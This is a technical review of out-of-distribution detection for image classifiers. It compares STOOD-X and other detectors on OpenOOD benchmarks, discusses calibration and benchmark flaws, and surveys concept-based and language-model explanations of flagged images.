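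U itself is a better score than its p-value. Computers round extremely small numbers to zero, and with 5,000 neighbours this happens to the p-value of any image whose distances are larger in more than about two thirds of pairs. All these images would tie, although some are much more unusual than others.

The limit on false alarms applies to the average over all classes, so some classes may exceed it. Comparing the new image only with held-out images that the network assigned to the same class makes the limit hold for each predicted class. The limit also covers misclassified ID images, since the held-out images include the same kinds of mistakes. However, a test at the 5% level needs at least 19 held-out images for each predicted class, or about 19,000 for the thousand classes of ImageNet.

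In *An Online Statistical Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ma, Zou and Liu (2025) observe that research has concentrated on better scores and neglected the rule that turns a score into a decision. The weakness in STOOD-X reflects this wider neglect. Their algorithm treats detection as a series of hypothesis tests and controls the false discovery rate as images arrive. This requires valid p-values, so a user of STOOD-X would have to calibrate its test before applying such a rule.

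## Benchmark comparisons of detection performance

No detector performs best on every benchmark. STOOD-X had the highest near-OOD AUROC of twelve detectors on ImageNet when the classifier was a vision transformer, but at least two others beat it on each of four other combinations of dataset and network. Such rankings can change completely depending on how the network was trained, and users cannot tell from even a high AUROC how many false alarms to expect.

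### The OpenOOD benchmark

Zhang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers and found no consistent choice of ID and OOD images. OpenOOD fixes these choices and supplies trained networks, so that researchers can compare results across papers. Version 1.5 has four standard benchmarks:

| ID dataset | Network | Near-OOD collections | Far-OOD collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers, Textures, Places365 scenes |
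| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | The same four |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50 or a transformer | SSB-hard, NINCO | The same three |

ImageNet-1K is the standard 1,000-class ImageNet, and ImageNet-200 uses 200 of those classes. SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 other categories in a larger version of ImageNet. The main measures are AUROC and FPR95, averaged over the datasets in each group, so NINCO's 5,879 images have the same weight as SSB-hard's 49,000. OpenOOD also provides separate validation images for choosing a detector's settings, and the OOD classes in these images do not appear in the test set.

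Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods and found no overall winner. The nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues was the best post-hoc detector for near-OOD images on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 90.6%, but reached only 71.1% on ImageNet-1K. ASH was the best post-hoc detector on ImageNet-1K, with 78.2%, but reached only 75.3% on CIFAR-10. Methods that change how the network is trained did best on the CIFAR datasets, and post-hoc detectors did best on ImageNet-1K.

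### The main rivals

The relative Mahalanobis detector subtracts an image's distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all training images from its distance to the nearest class centre. Unusual features unrelated to the classes add to both distances, so their effects largely cancel.

ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines features with logits. The feature vectors of training images vary mostly along a limited number of directions. ViM takes the part of a new image's feature vector that lies outside those directions and converts its length into the logit of a virtual extra class. The softmax probability of that class is the detector score.

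ASH removes a large share of the activations in a late layer, using a percentile as the cut-off, and computes an energy score from the rest (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024, *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*).

COMBOOD adds a neighbour distance to a Mahalanobis distance. Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026), in *COMBOOD*, a method first presented at a conference in 2024, define a confidence score. With the sign reversed, so that a higher score means a more unusual image, it is

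score = √n × ln(d_N) + d_M²/2 + a constant

where d_N is the distance to the nearest neighbours, d_M is the Mahalanobis distance and n is the number of features. With 512 features, doubling the neighbour distance adds 15.7 to the score, as much as raising d_M² by about 31. Rajasekaran and colleagues wanted to avoid weights that a user would have to choose, but √n still acts as a weight.

The neighbour distance uses the same scaled feature vectors as the detector by Sun and colleagues. The Mahalanobis distance instead uses the highest and lowest values that enter each activation layer of the network, which restores some of the information about size that scaling removes.

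On CIFAR-10, Rajasekaran and colleagues report a near-OOD AUROC of 91.1% for COMBOOD and 90.6% for the nearest-neighbour detector. Luengo and Herrera reimplemented COMBOOD and found the opposite order, with 90.1% for COMBOOD and 90.7% for the nearest-neighbour detector.

### STOOD-X against eleven detectors

Luengo and Herrera compared STOOD-X, their test on neighbour distances, with 11 post-hoc detectors, which they selected for ranking in the top two on at least one dataset of the OpenOOD leaderboard. The near-OOD AUROC of STOOD-X and seven of its rivals was:

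| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOOD-X | 89.5% | 80.4% | 82.2% | 77.7% | 81.9% |
| COMBOOD | 90.1% | 80.7% | 83.3% | 80.5% | 79.6% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.5% | 80.3% | 82.9% | 80.6% | 80.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.7% | 80.2% | 81.8% | 70.1% | 74.1% |
| Temperature scaling | 82.2% | 80.9% | 85.1% | 67.7% | 58.9% |
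| ViM | 88.5% | 74.8% | 78.8% | 64.5% | 77.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 86.7% | 58.8% | 62.5% | 76.0% | 79.0% |
| ASH | 74.1% | 78.4% | 82.1% | 36.3% | 53.2% |
| Rank of STOOD-X among all 12, near-OOD | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Rank of STOOD-X among all 12, far-OOD | 5 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant, fitted on held-out ID images, before applying softmax.

With the transformer, STOOD-X beat relative Mahalanobis by 1.9 percentage points on near-OOD images. On far-OOD images it reached 92.2%, slightly behind four other detectors, led by ViM at 92.8%. Averaged over the five near-OOD columns, COMBOOD reached 82.9%, relative Mahalanobis 82.7% and STOOD-X 82.3%. STOOD-X is therefore consistently good, but not the best detector overall in the table.

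The settings favour STOOD-X a little, because Luengo and Herrera tuned its share of features on the test collections rather than on OpenOOD's validation images. Their best listed result for the transformer with 500 neighbours is 81.7%, not 81.9%, which would still put STOOD-X first.

Some of the paired near-OOD and far-OOD results also come from different versions of the detector, although a user has to pick one. On ImageNet-200, the near-OOD result uses half the features and the far-OOD result uses all of them. The effect is again small, since using half the features for both lowers the far-OOD AUROC from 90.5% to 90.3%.

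Like STOOD-X, COMBOOD was tuned on test data. Rajasekaran and colleagues compared values of a constant in its Mahalanobis distance by the AUROC each achieved on test sets.

The results for temperature scaling need more caution. On CIFAR-10, Luengo and Herrera's figures for several detectors match those of Novello and colleagues to within rounding, which suggests that both teams used the same trained network. But Novello and colleagues report a near-OOD AUROC of 87.7% for temperature scaling, compared with 82.2% in the table above.

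### ASH on two sets of ResNet-50 weights

In Luengo and Herrera's comparison, ASH with the ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 36.3% on near-OOD images and 30.5% on far-OOD images. An AUROC below 50% means the detector tends to rate OOD images as more familiar than ID images. Reversing ASH's scores would give 69.5% on far-OOD images, but a user without OOD images would have no reason to reverse them.

Zhang and colleagues measured 78.2% and 95.7% for the same detector and architecture, but the two teams' networks have different learned weights. Zhang and colleagues' network classified 76.2% of ImageNet images correctly, and Luengo and Herrera's classified 80.4%. Both teams took their weights from the torchvision library, which offers an older and a newer set for ResNet-50. The accuracies suggest that Zhang and colleagues used the older set and Luengo and Herrera used the newer one, which comes from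 a different training recipe.

The weights affected other detectors too. Each cell gives the near-OOD AUROC followed by the far-OOD AUROC:

| Detector | Zhang and colleagues | Luengo and Herrera |
|---|---|---|
| ASH | 78.2% / 95.7% | 36.3% / 30.5% |
| ReAct | 77.4% / 93.7% | 36.1% / 36.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 77.0% / 86.4% | 80.6% / 87.5% |
| ViM | 72.1% / 92.7% | 64.5% / 92.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.1% / 90.2% | 70.1% / 88.6% |
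| Mahalanobis | 55.4% / 74.3% | 76.0% / 93.5% |

ReAct, which caps unusually large numbers inside the network, also failed, while the Mahalanobis detector improved by about 20 points. A programming error is a less likely explanation for ASH's failure, because ASH reached 94.2% on far-OOD images for ImageNet-200 in the same comparison. The pattern also fits *One Model, Many Behaviors*, which found that many detectors do worse when training departs from the standard recipe.

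STOOD-X's third place on the ResNet-50 therefore applies to one set of weights. Luengo and Herrera give no result for the other set, on which ASH and ReAct work well.

The transformer result is better supported. Both teams report 81.1% classification accuracy for that network, so they probably used the same weights. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that ASH and ReAct perform worse on transformers and that relative Mahalanobis works much better on them than on a ResNet.

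### The leaderboard and vision-language models

OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) is a public leaderboard that covers more than 35 methods and their combinations. When it opened, ASH had the best near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K, 82.2%, using a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which mixes altered copies of each training image. This is slightly higher than STOOD-X's 81.9% with the transformer.

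Many newer detectors use vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from images paired with text. The user supplies the names of the ID classes, and the model scores how well an image matches each name. These scores serve as logits, so the softmax baseline can use them without further training. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, CLIP clearly outperformed an ordinary classifier of the same size on far-OOD images, but the results on near-OOD images were mixed. DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled images, outperformed the ordinary classifier on both kinds after the researchers trained one layer on top of it.

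In 2026 there was still no agreed best detector. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports state-of-the-art results on a variety of tests. Its detector addresses a mismatch between text and image features by learning a typical image representation for each class from the stream of incoming images. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced three harder benchmarks. Recent CLIP-based detectors performed poorly on them to varying degrees, and none consistently outperformed the others.

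For these models, OOD means that a picture falls outside the user's list of classes, not that it is new to the model, since CLIP may well have seen many of the OOD test classes during training. A detector that keeps learning from incoming images also complicates calibration, because its scoring rule changes, and the conformal guarantee requires the same fixed rule for the calibration images and the new one.

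### ID objects in OOD test sets

An OOD test set may contain objects from the ID classes. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because they overlapped with the CIFAR classes. Overlap can occur even when the class names differ, since a photograph labelled "fishing rod" may also show a fish that belongs to an ID class.

ID images mislabeled as OOD limit the AUROC that a detector can reach. If 10% of the images labeled OOD are actually ID and get the same scores as other ID images, a perfect detector has an AUROC of 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%. A detector that would have an AUROC of 95% on correctly labeled data has a measured AUROC of 90.5%. Wrongly flagging the mislabeled images as OOD raises a detector's measured AUROC, so the labeling errors can also change the ranking of detectors.

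Julian Bitterwolf and colleagues created NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") in 2023 to avoid this problem. They selected its 5,879 images by hand. OpenOOD uses NINCO as one of two near-OOD collections for ImageNet, but still includes the other collections in its averages.

Benchmarks can also overstate the performance of methods that train on OOD images when those images overlap with the OOD test images. In outlier exposure, the network learns to give uncertain predictions on a collection of outliers. Wang and colleagues found that this method scored almost perfectly on the usual CIFAR-10 tests but performed poorly on larger ones. They attribute much of its success to training outliers that resemble the OOD test images. In the first version of OpenOOD, the two sets even shared classes, which version 1.5 corrected.

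The standard benchmarks also leave out ID images taken under new conditions. Zhang and colleagues added such images of the ImageNet classes, including blurred and otherwise corrupted pictures, drawings and other styles, and newly collected photographs, and counted them all as ID. Most detectors lost more than 10 percentage points of near-OOD AUROC, with the softmax baseline falling from 76.0% to 60.8%. A detector may therefore do well on the standard benchmarks and still raise too many false alarms in use, for example by flagging every blurred photograph of a dog. Luengo and Herrera tested STOOD-X only on the standard benchmarks.

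### Chance differences between detectors

A measured AUROC depends on which ID images are in the test set. Novello and colleagues propose the conformal AUROC to account for this. An ordinary AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of OOD images caught against the share of ID images flagged (the false-alarm rate) at every threshold. The conformal version replaces each measured false-alarm rate with a higher one, using a correction like the one by Bates and colleagues. With 99% probability, the corrected rates are at least as high as the true rates at all thresholds simultaneously.

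The correction usually lowers results by 1 to 2 percentage points. For near-OOD images on CIFAR-10, it lowered the nearest-neighbour detector's result from 90.7% to 89.7%, which was still the highest. Corrections were larger on an anomaly detection benchmark, where many test sets are smaller.

A lead of less than 1 point can still be real, because the correction gives a cautious estimate for one detector and does not test the difference between two. All detectors are tested on the same images, so an unlucky sample tends to shift their scores in the same direction. But the correction accounts only for variation from the ID images, and results also vary with the OOD images and the network.

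Detection performance can depend more on the trained network than on which images are sampled. Zhang and colleagues trained each CIFAR network three times. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of AUROC across the three networks was 0.2 percentage points for the nearest-neighbour detector and 2.4 points for the Mahalanobis detector. STOOD-X and relative Mahalanobis differ by less than 0.01 points on that benchmark, far too little to rank them.

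The 1.9-point lead on ImageNet with the transformer is harder to dismiss. With 45,000 ID images and NINCO's 5,879 OOD images, an AUROC near 82% has a random error of about 0.3 points, by a standard approximation. But both teams used a single set of weights for that network, so it is unknown how much the lead would vary if the network were retrained.

#### Cross-validation over OOD classes

A larger test set reduces random error only for the classes it contains. A detector may do well on bottles and apples and badly on some other near-OOD class, and more pictures of bottles would not reveal this. Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025), in *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, therefore vary the classes as well as the images:

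1. They divide the ID images into equal parts, each with the same mix of classes.
2. They divide the OOD classes into the same number of parts and keep all images of a class together.
3. In each round, they test on one ID part and one OOD part. The detector trains on the remaining ID parts and, if it uses outliers, on the remaining OOD parts.

With 20 OOD classes split into five parts, for example, each round tests the detector on four classes that were not in its training data. Ordinary cross-validation would spread each class's images over all the parts, so a detector trained with outliers would be tested on classes that were also in its training data.

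To check the scheme, Urrea-Castaño and colleagues first ran many experiments to establish which detectors differ significantly. They then measured how well the scheme found the same differences, on a scale where 10 means complete agreement. The best result was 9.86. The main drawback is that each round requires training the classifier again, which takes a lot of computation for ImageNet. Herrera co-authored both this scheme and STOOD-X, but the STOOD-X comparison uses OpenOOD's fixed data split.

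### The argument that detectors answer the wrong questions

Li and colleagues argue that better benchmarks and scores cannot fix a basic mismatch between what detectors measure and whether an image comes from a different source than the training data. Feature-based detectors measure whether the image is far from the training images in the network's feature space, while logit-based detectors measure whether the network's class prediction is uncertain.

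#### Uncertain ID images and confident OOD images

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure how to label them, even though they are still ID. Li and colleagues tested how well logit-based detectors could distinguish these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of pictures from other classes, and found an AUROC of only about 60%.

Detectors also often mistake OOD images for in-distribution ones. On pictures of striped textures, all the logit-based detectors tested performed at about chance level. Across 14 ImageNet networks, the average FPR95 of such detectors was over 60%, so they accepted most OOD images.

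#### Features that do not separate the images

For feature-based detectors, Li and colleagues used labelled examples to train an "oracle", a linear classifier that separates ID from OOD feature vectors. No user could build this oracle in advance. Even with the largest network, a DINOv2 model trained on a vast collection of internet images, its AUROC for separating ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 percentage points below 100%.

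In a second experiment, Li and colleagues measured how much irrelevant features hurt detection. They used the OOD images to find the directions in feature space that worked best for the Mahalanobis detector. Keeping only those directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one OOD collection made detection worse on others, so users cannot select them without knowing what the OOD images will look like. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM are designed to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions using ID images alone. On the transformers, they performed only slightly better than the plain Mahalanobis detector, or worse.

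#### A better model of ID data can be a worse detector

Li and colleagues show with a simple example that modelling the ID source more accurately may not help either. ID values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and OOD values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ID source assigns low probability to values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A model centred far to the left of all the data describes the ID source poorly, but it assigns the lowest probability to the highest values and reaches 92.1%. It does better because the OOD values happen to lie on the right, and it would do worse than chance if they lay on the left.

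#### How far the argument reaches

Li and colleagues' experiments support a narrower claim than their paper's title. They call the oracle's remaining error irreducible for any method based on features, but their oracle is limited to a linear boundary. A nearest-neighbour detector can have a curved boundary, so it could in principle separate images that the oracle confuses. The oracle also uses only the last layer before the logits. Haroush and colleagues' MaSF gained most of its power from using all layers, although it remained weak on near-OOD images, for which Li and colleagues' case is strongest.

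STOOD-X and the predicted-class version of MaSF are designed to flag both OOD images and ID images that are ambiguous to the classifier. OpenOOD counts flags on ID images as errors, but a user who wants to know whether to trust a label should also be warned about ambiguous ID images.

Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether to detect changed images or to classify them correctly. For example, outlier exposure improved detection on most of their new-class tests but lowered the classifier's accuracy on altered ID images by more than 10%. They also suggest training on many classes, which generally improves detection, and call for methods that estimate the probability that an image comes from a different source. That probability also depends on how common OOD images are, as the earlier base-rate example showed.

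### AUROC and the false-alarm rate

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks OOD images above ID images, but it does not determine the false-alarm rate at the threshold a user chooses. For example, suppose the scores of ID images follow a normal distribution and the threshold gives 5% false alarms. If a new camera raises every score, ID and OOD alike, by one standard deviation, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. With the threshold unchanged, however, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 26%.

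A detector with a high AUROC can also have a poor trade-off between false alarms and power. With 500 neighbours and the transformer, STOOD-X had an AUROC of 91.2% on far-OOD images and 81.7% on near-OOD images. If the ID and OOD scores were normally distributed with equal variance, a threshold with 5% false alarms would catch only about 61% of far-OOD images and 36% of near-OOD images. These are rough estimates, but Luengo and Herrera also measured a poor trade-off, with a threshold that caught 95% of far-OOD images flagging 33% of ID images.

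OpenOOD's version of FPR95 sets its threshold using the OOD test images, so users still need a calibration set to find a usable threshold. AUROC helps users choose between detectors if it was measured on the same trained network.

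## Explanations shown on individual flagged images

Most published support for explanations of flagged images consists of examples that the researchers chose themselves. These examples show that an explanation can reveal when a classifier relies on something irrelevant, such as the background, but not how often explanations do so.

Why the classifier gave a flagged image its label is a separate question from why the detector flagged it. For example, a classifier may label a rock "fox" because of the rock's colour, while the detector flags the picture because it has no fox's face. Many explanations account for the label better than they account for the flag.

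### Neighbouring images as reasons

If a detector scores an image by its distance to training images, the nearest training images are a natural explanation. The detector used them to compute the score, and a person can judge the resemblance without knowing how the network works. However, neighbours show only that the network represents two images similarly, so the person still has to guess which shared property is responsible.

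Papernot and McDaniel illustrate this with DkNN, their method for checking a label against those of similar training images. Stock and Cissé had found that an ImageNet classifier labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football "basketball", which they saw as a sign of racial bias. Papernot and McDaniel repeated the experiment and retrieved the ten nearest training images from the "basketball" class. Seven showed black players and three white players, with a ball that resembled the football in colour and position. When they cropped the football out of the photograph, the label changed to "racket". The nearest images in that class all showed white tennis players, dressed in white like Obama and on a similar green background.

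Papernot and McDaniel conclude that the football, as well as skin colour, contributed to the first label. The cropping is better evidence for this than the neighbours are, because cropping the picture changed the label. The skin colour of the neighbours is hard to interpret, since all ten came from the predicted class. If about 70% of the training images in that class show black players, one would expect seven out of ten by chance. The example also explains only a label, since it does not involve a flag.

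### Tracing a class score back to the pixels

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produces a heat map by dividing the logit of a class among the pixels. It starts at the logit and works backwards through the network. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, give the rule for one step. A neuron j adds up contributions z_ij from the neurons i in the layer below, where z_ij is the output of neuron i multiplied by the weight of the connection. If neuron j has relevance R_j, it passes back to neuron i

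R_(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j, where z_j is the sum of all contributions to neuron j

The relevance of neuron i is the sum of the relevance it receives from all the neurons above it. Each neuron passes on all its relevance, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. Some contributions are negative, and a region with negative relevance counts as evidence against the class.

An ordinary LRP heat map shows where the evidence is but not what the network detected there. Achtibat and colleagues introduced concept relevance propagation (CRP), which shows both by letting relevance flow only through chosen channels of a layer. CRP usually treats each channel as one concept.

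In an invented example, the logit for "dog" is 10. A "fur" channel contributes 6 and an "eye" channel contributes 4. The fur channel gets three quarters of its input from the dog's back and the rest from its head, while the eye channel gets all its input from the head. The relevance of each region is then:

| Heat map | Back | Head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP, fur only | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| CRP, eye only | 0 | 4 | 4 |
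| LRP, both together | 4.5 | 5.5 | 10 |

The CRP maps show that fur contributed more than the eyes, although the LRP map highlights the head, which might suggest that the eyes mattered most. Real layers have hundreds of channels, so the user sees only the few with the highest relevance.

The user also needs to know what a channel responds to. Achtibat and colleagues show reference images in which the channel contributed most to a class score. They prefer these to the images that activate the channel most strongly, because a channel can respond strongly without supporting the label. For example, a picture of a remote control activated a channel for keyboard keys, but that channel counted against the label "remote control". A person then names the concept, for example "red spot" for part of a woodpecker's head, though Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that these names are subjective.

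In one example from Achtibat and colleagues, the heat map for a picture of a safe highlighted a watermark, and CRP identified channels that respond to white strokes. The heat map alone would not have shown how much the label depended on the watermark, so they switched off the 20 most relevant channels in that region one after another. They found that the watermark had helped the classifier but was not decisive. One of the channels also helped to recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so removing it altogether could harm the classification of other classes.

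### The explanation stage of STOOD-X

STOOD-X, the test on neighbour distances by Sevillano-García, Luengo and Herrera, combines neighbours with concept heat maps. Its explanation stage has two steps:

1. It finds the training images closest to the new image in feature space.
2. It takes the features most present in those neighbours and marks where each one appears, both in the neighbours and in the new image.

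The user then compares the marked regions. A feature should mark the same kind of thing in all the pictures if the image is ID, whereas the regions should have nothing meaningful in common if it is OOD. Sevillano-García and colleagues use the explanation to ask for the user's judgment, and the user can reject a flag or stop an image that the detector accepted. They consider the explanation most useful for flagged images and uncertain cases.

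#### The tench and the fox

Sevillano-García and colleagues present two cases. The first is an ImageNet test image of a man holding a tench, a freshwater fish. Its p-value is 52%, so the detector does not flag it. The second is a picture from NINCO, a collection without any ImageNet classes, which the classifier labelled "fox". Its p-value is 2%, so a test at the 5% level flags it. (Neither p-value measures how likely the image is to be ID.) The three most prominent features in each image were:

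| Image | Feature | Region it marks in the image | What the user should conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tench | Fish | The fish | The classifier uses the right evidence |
| Tench | Person's head | The head of the man holding the fish | The classifier also relies on people who hold fish |
| Tench | Background | The background | This feature is irrelevant to the class |
| "Fox" | Fox's face | A stone in the centre | There is no fox's face |
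| "Fox" | Stones | Stones in the background, as in the neighbours | The classifier associates foxes with stones |
| "Fox" | Fox's back | The same central stone | There is no fox's back |

For the tench, the user should accept the label but tell the developers to stop the classifier from using the second and third features to recognise this class. The user could also propose adding the picture to the stored ID images. For the supposed fox, the user should confirm the flag, so that nobody acts on the label, and report that the classifier relies on the background.

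The heat maps in the fox case explain the label better than they explain the flag. CRP traces a class score, so it shows why the network predicted "fox". The stones that the picture shares with its neighbours bring it closer to them in feature space, so they cannot be the reason for the flag. The absence of a face may be the reason, but the heat maps do not measure how much it adds to the distances.

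The neighbours shown to the user are partly faithful to the detector, although Sevillano-García and colleagues call their explanation faithful without that limit. The test uses neighbours, but the p-value depends on the distances of 500 of them, and the user sees only two neighbours and no distances.

#### How much two cases can show

Even the claim that the classifier relies on stones needs a further test, such as replacing the stones with grass and checking whether the label "fox" disappears. Papernot and McDaniel ran a similar test when they cropped out the football. Without such a test, the heat map suggests a shortcut but does not show how much the label depends on it.

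Two cases chosen by the researchers are not enough to estimate how often explanations reveal shortcuts. That would require a random sample of flagged images. If the explanations revealed a confirmed shortcut in each of 30 randomly chosen images, one could conclude with 95% confidence that they do so for at least 90% of flagged images. In the abstract of the journal version, Sevillano-García and colleagues also claim that the explanations foster trust, but neither case tests how users respond.

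### Comparing an image with class prototypes

In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023), the detector score itself comes from concepts. The method, PCX (prototypical concept-based explanations), works as follows:

1. For each training image, it computes how much every concept contributed to the score of the image's class. This gives a list of concept relevances.
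2. It fits one or more bell-shaped clouds to the lists of each class. The centre of each cloud is a prototype, which represents a typical way of recognising the class. For example, one flamingo prototype represents flamingos standing in water.
3. It computes how likely the new image's list is under the clouds of the predicted class, and flags the image if the likelihood is low.
4. It subtracts the prototype's relevances from those of the image. Positive differences are overused concepts, and negative ones are underused concepts.

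A correctly labelled flamingo had a slightly low likelihood because the network relied on water more than usual and on the colour red less than usual. PCX flagged a correctly labelled ostrich behind a fence, and a "fence" concept was highly relevant to the image but not to the prototype.

PCX explains the flag more directly than the STOOD-X heat maps, because its score and explanation use the same relevances. But the plain differences from the prototype don't account for how much each concept normally varies. Suppose that "water" and "red" both differ from the prototype by 15 points, with standard deviations of 5 and 15 points. If they vary independently, water contributes (15/5)² = 9 to the squared distance behind the score, and red contributes only 1. Dreyer and colleagues describe a fuller breakdown that accounts for this variation and for unusual combinations of concepts.

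They also tested PCX as a detector. The average AUROC over three networks and four OOD collections was:

| ID collection | PCX | Energy | Softmax baseline | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 98.0% | 87.4% | 92.0% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.2% | 89.5% | 85.5% | 64.7% |
| ImageNet (50 classes) | 99.1% | 99.6% | 95.9% | 84.3% |

PCX was clearly best on the bird photographs, but much of its lead over the energy score comes from one network, where the energy score averaged only 71%. On the other two networks, the energy score averaged 95% to 96% and PCX averaged 98% to 99%. The OOD pictures were mostly scenes, textures and other images unlike the training classes, so the results do not show how well PCX would detect a near-OOD image, such as a bird of an unfamiliar species.

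#### When a shortcut looks ordinary

PCX can also explain why a detector missed an OOD image. The classifier labeled a blurred picture from the LSUN scene collection "Windsor tie", and PCX found it similar to a prototype of that class. Blur was the most relevant concept for both the picture and the prototype, because many training images of Windsor ties are low-resolution.

The case reveals a weakness in both PCX and the classifier. PCX measures whether the network uses concepts in its usual way, which may be wrong. For the ImageNet class "carton", the prototype's most characteristic concept was a watermark, and the network had learned from another group of training images to use cats as evidence for cartons. PCX may therefore accept new images that contain the same shortcuts. Dreyer and colleagues recommend inspecting the prototypes for such shortcuts before using them to check predictions.

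*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) applies PCX to models that outline floods and find cars. PCX compares each prediction with the nearest prototype and labels the prediction as ordinary or an outlier.

### Concepts from sparse autoencoders

A single channel may respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to name. Two methods from 2026 therefore learn concepts with a sparse autoencoder. This network converts a layer's features into a list of concept activations, nearly all zero, and can reconstruct the features from that list. Ideally, each concept corresponds to one recognisable thing.

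*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) describes SAID, a detector that uses sparse autoencoders trained on several layers of a classifier. SAID compares an image's concept activations with the average activations of the predicted class and flags the image if their cosine similarity is low. This similarity is a sum with one term per concept, so SAID could explain a flag by showing the user which concepts typical of the class are missing.

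The researchers had GPT-5.5 name each concept from the 25 training images that activated it most strongly. Activated concepts tended to fit the picture better for ID images than for OOD images. This supports the general idea, but the name of a particular concept can still be wrong.

With a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, SAID averaged 92.4% AUROC across eight OOD datasets, compared with 89.4% for the best of seven other detectors. It matched the relative Mahalanobis detector on the two near-OOD datasets. With a ResNet-50, SAID's average lead was only 0.3 percentage points, and it did worse than relative Mahalanobis on both near-OOD datasets.

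*When Confidence Lacks Concepts* (Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse concepts to test medical classifiers. Its method, CAPS, adds the main concepts of the predicted class to an image's features and measures how much that class's logit changes. An in-distribution image already contains these concepts, so adding more of them should have little effect. CAPS flags the image if the change is large. It had the highest AUROC of 13 detectors on retinal scans (93.7%) and tissue slides (95.3%). On endoscopy images it scored 79.6%, below the Mahalanobis detector's 84.1%. Chhetri and colleagues attribute this weaker result to the small training set.

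They also asked a clinical expert, who did not know which image was which, to describe groups of images that activated the same concept and pick out the image that did not belong. The expert recognised features such as the opening of the stomach into the intestine, and noted that they were missing from the OOD images. These descriptions are better evidence than names chosen by the researchers. But Chhetri and colleagues had selected OOD images that barely activated the concepts, so the exercise does not show how often OOD images lack them.

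### Explaining a flag in words

SAID labels the concepts that produce its score. Another approach is to ask a vision-language model what is wrong with the image. Pohland and Tomlin (2025) tested this in *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals* on images for which they knew the right answer.

One study used a classifier for terrain in a simulated lunar landscape and another for German speed-limit signs. For each classifier, it used 600 images with a low competency score, which is the top softmax probability multiplied by an estimate of the probability that the image is in-distribution. Each image had one of six known problems, such as an unfamiliar object, too much brightness or added noise. The 11-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.2 model received the image and a description of the training data and the score, and had to explain why the score was low.

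In some runs, the model also received a counterfactual, a similar image designed to have a high competency score. The best counterfactuals came from an autoencoder trained to reproduce the training images. It removed astronauts from lunar scenes, for example, and replaced the unfamiliar 2 on a "20" sign with a familiar digit. Pohland and Tomlin also tried adjusting the pixels directly until the score rose. This worked for at least 96% of the road sign images, but the changes were often invisible, so they didn't explain anything to a person.

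They judged by hand whether each answer named the true problem. The share of correct answers, without a counterfactual and with one from their most reliable method, was:

| Problem | Lunar, without | Lunar, with | Signs, without | Signs, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar object or digit | 8% | 25% | 2% | 0% |
| Brightness | 1% | 10% | 4% | 21% |
| Contrast | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |
| Saturation | 1% | 14% | 0% | 12% |
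| Noise | 6% | 73% | 10% | 64% |
| Pixelation | 91% | 85% | 98% | 81% |
| Average | 19% | 36% | 19% | 30% |

Without a counterfactual, the averages are close to the 17% that a model would get by naming the same problem every time. LLaMA was almost always right about pixelation and rarely right about the other problems, so it may have been naming pixelation nearly every time. Counterfactuals helped mainly with noise. The model almost never identified the unfamiliar digit on the road signs, even though this was the only sign problem that involved a new class. Its explanations also included made-up details and sometimes reversed the reason for the low score.

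Training the model on a few thousand images paired with correct explanations raised its average accuracy to between 96% and 100%. But the training covered the same six problems as the test, so the result does not show that the model could explain a problem it had not seen before, as users need it to do when an unexpected image arrives. LLaMA 3.2 is also far behind the best models of late 2026, so its low scores before this training are weak evidence of what current models can do.

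Other work asks models to explain strange images without involving a detector. One task in *CAVE* (2025) gives a model an image and a description of an anomaly in it, and asks the model to explain why the anomaly is unusual. *AnomalyJev* (2026) notes that evaluations often check only whether the model calls the image anomalous. It proposes splitting the explanation into claims and comparing each one with known facts about the image.

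A claim can pass such a check and still be unrelated to the flag. For instance, an image may be too bright, but the detector may have flagged it because of an unfamiliar object. A user could test the explanation by darkening the image and recomputing the score. If the score barely changes, brightness alone does not account for the flag.

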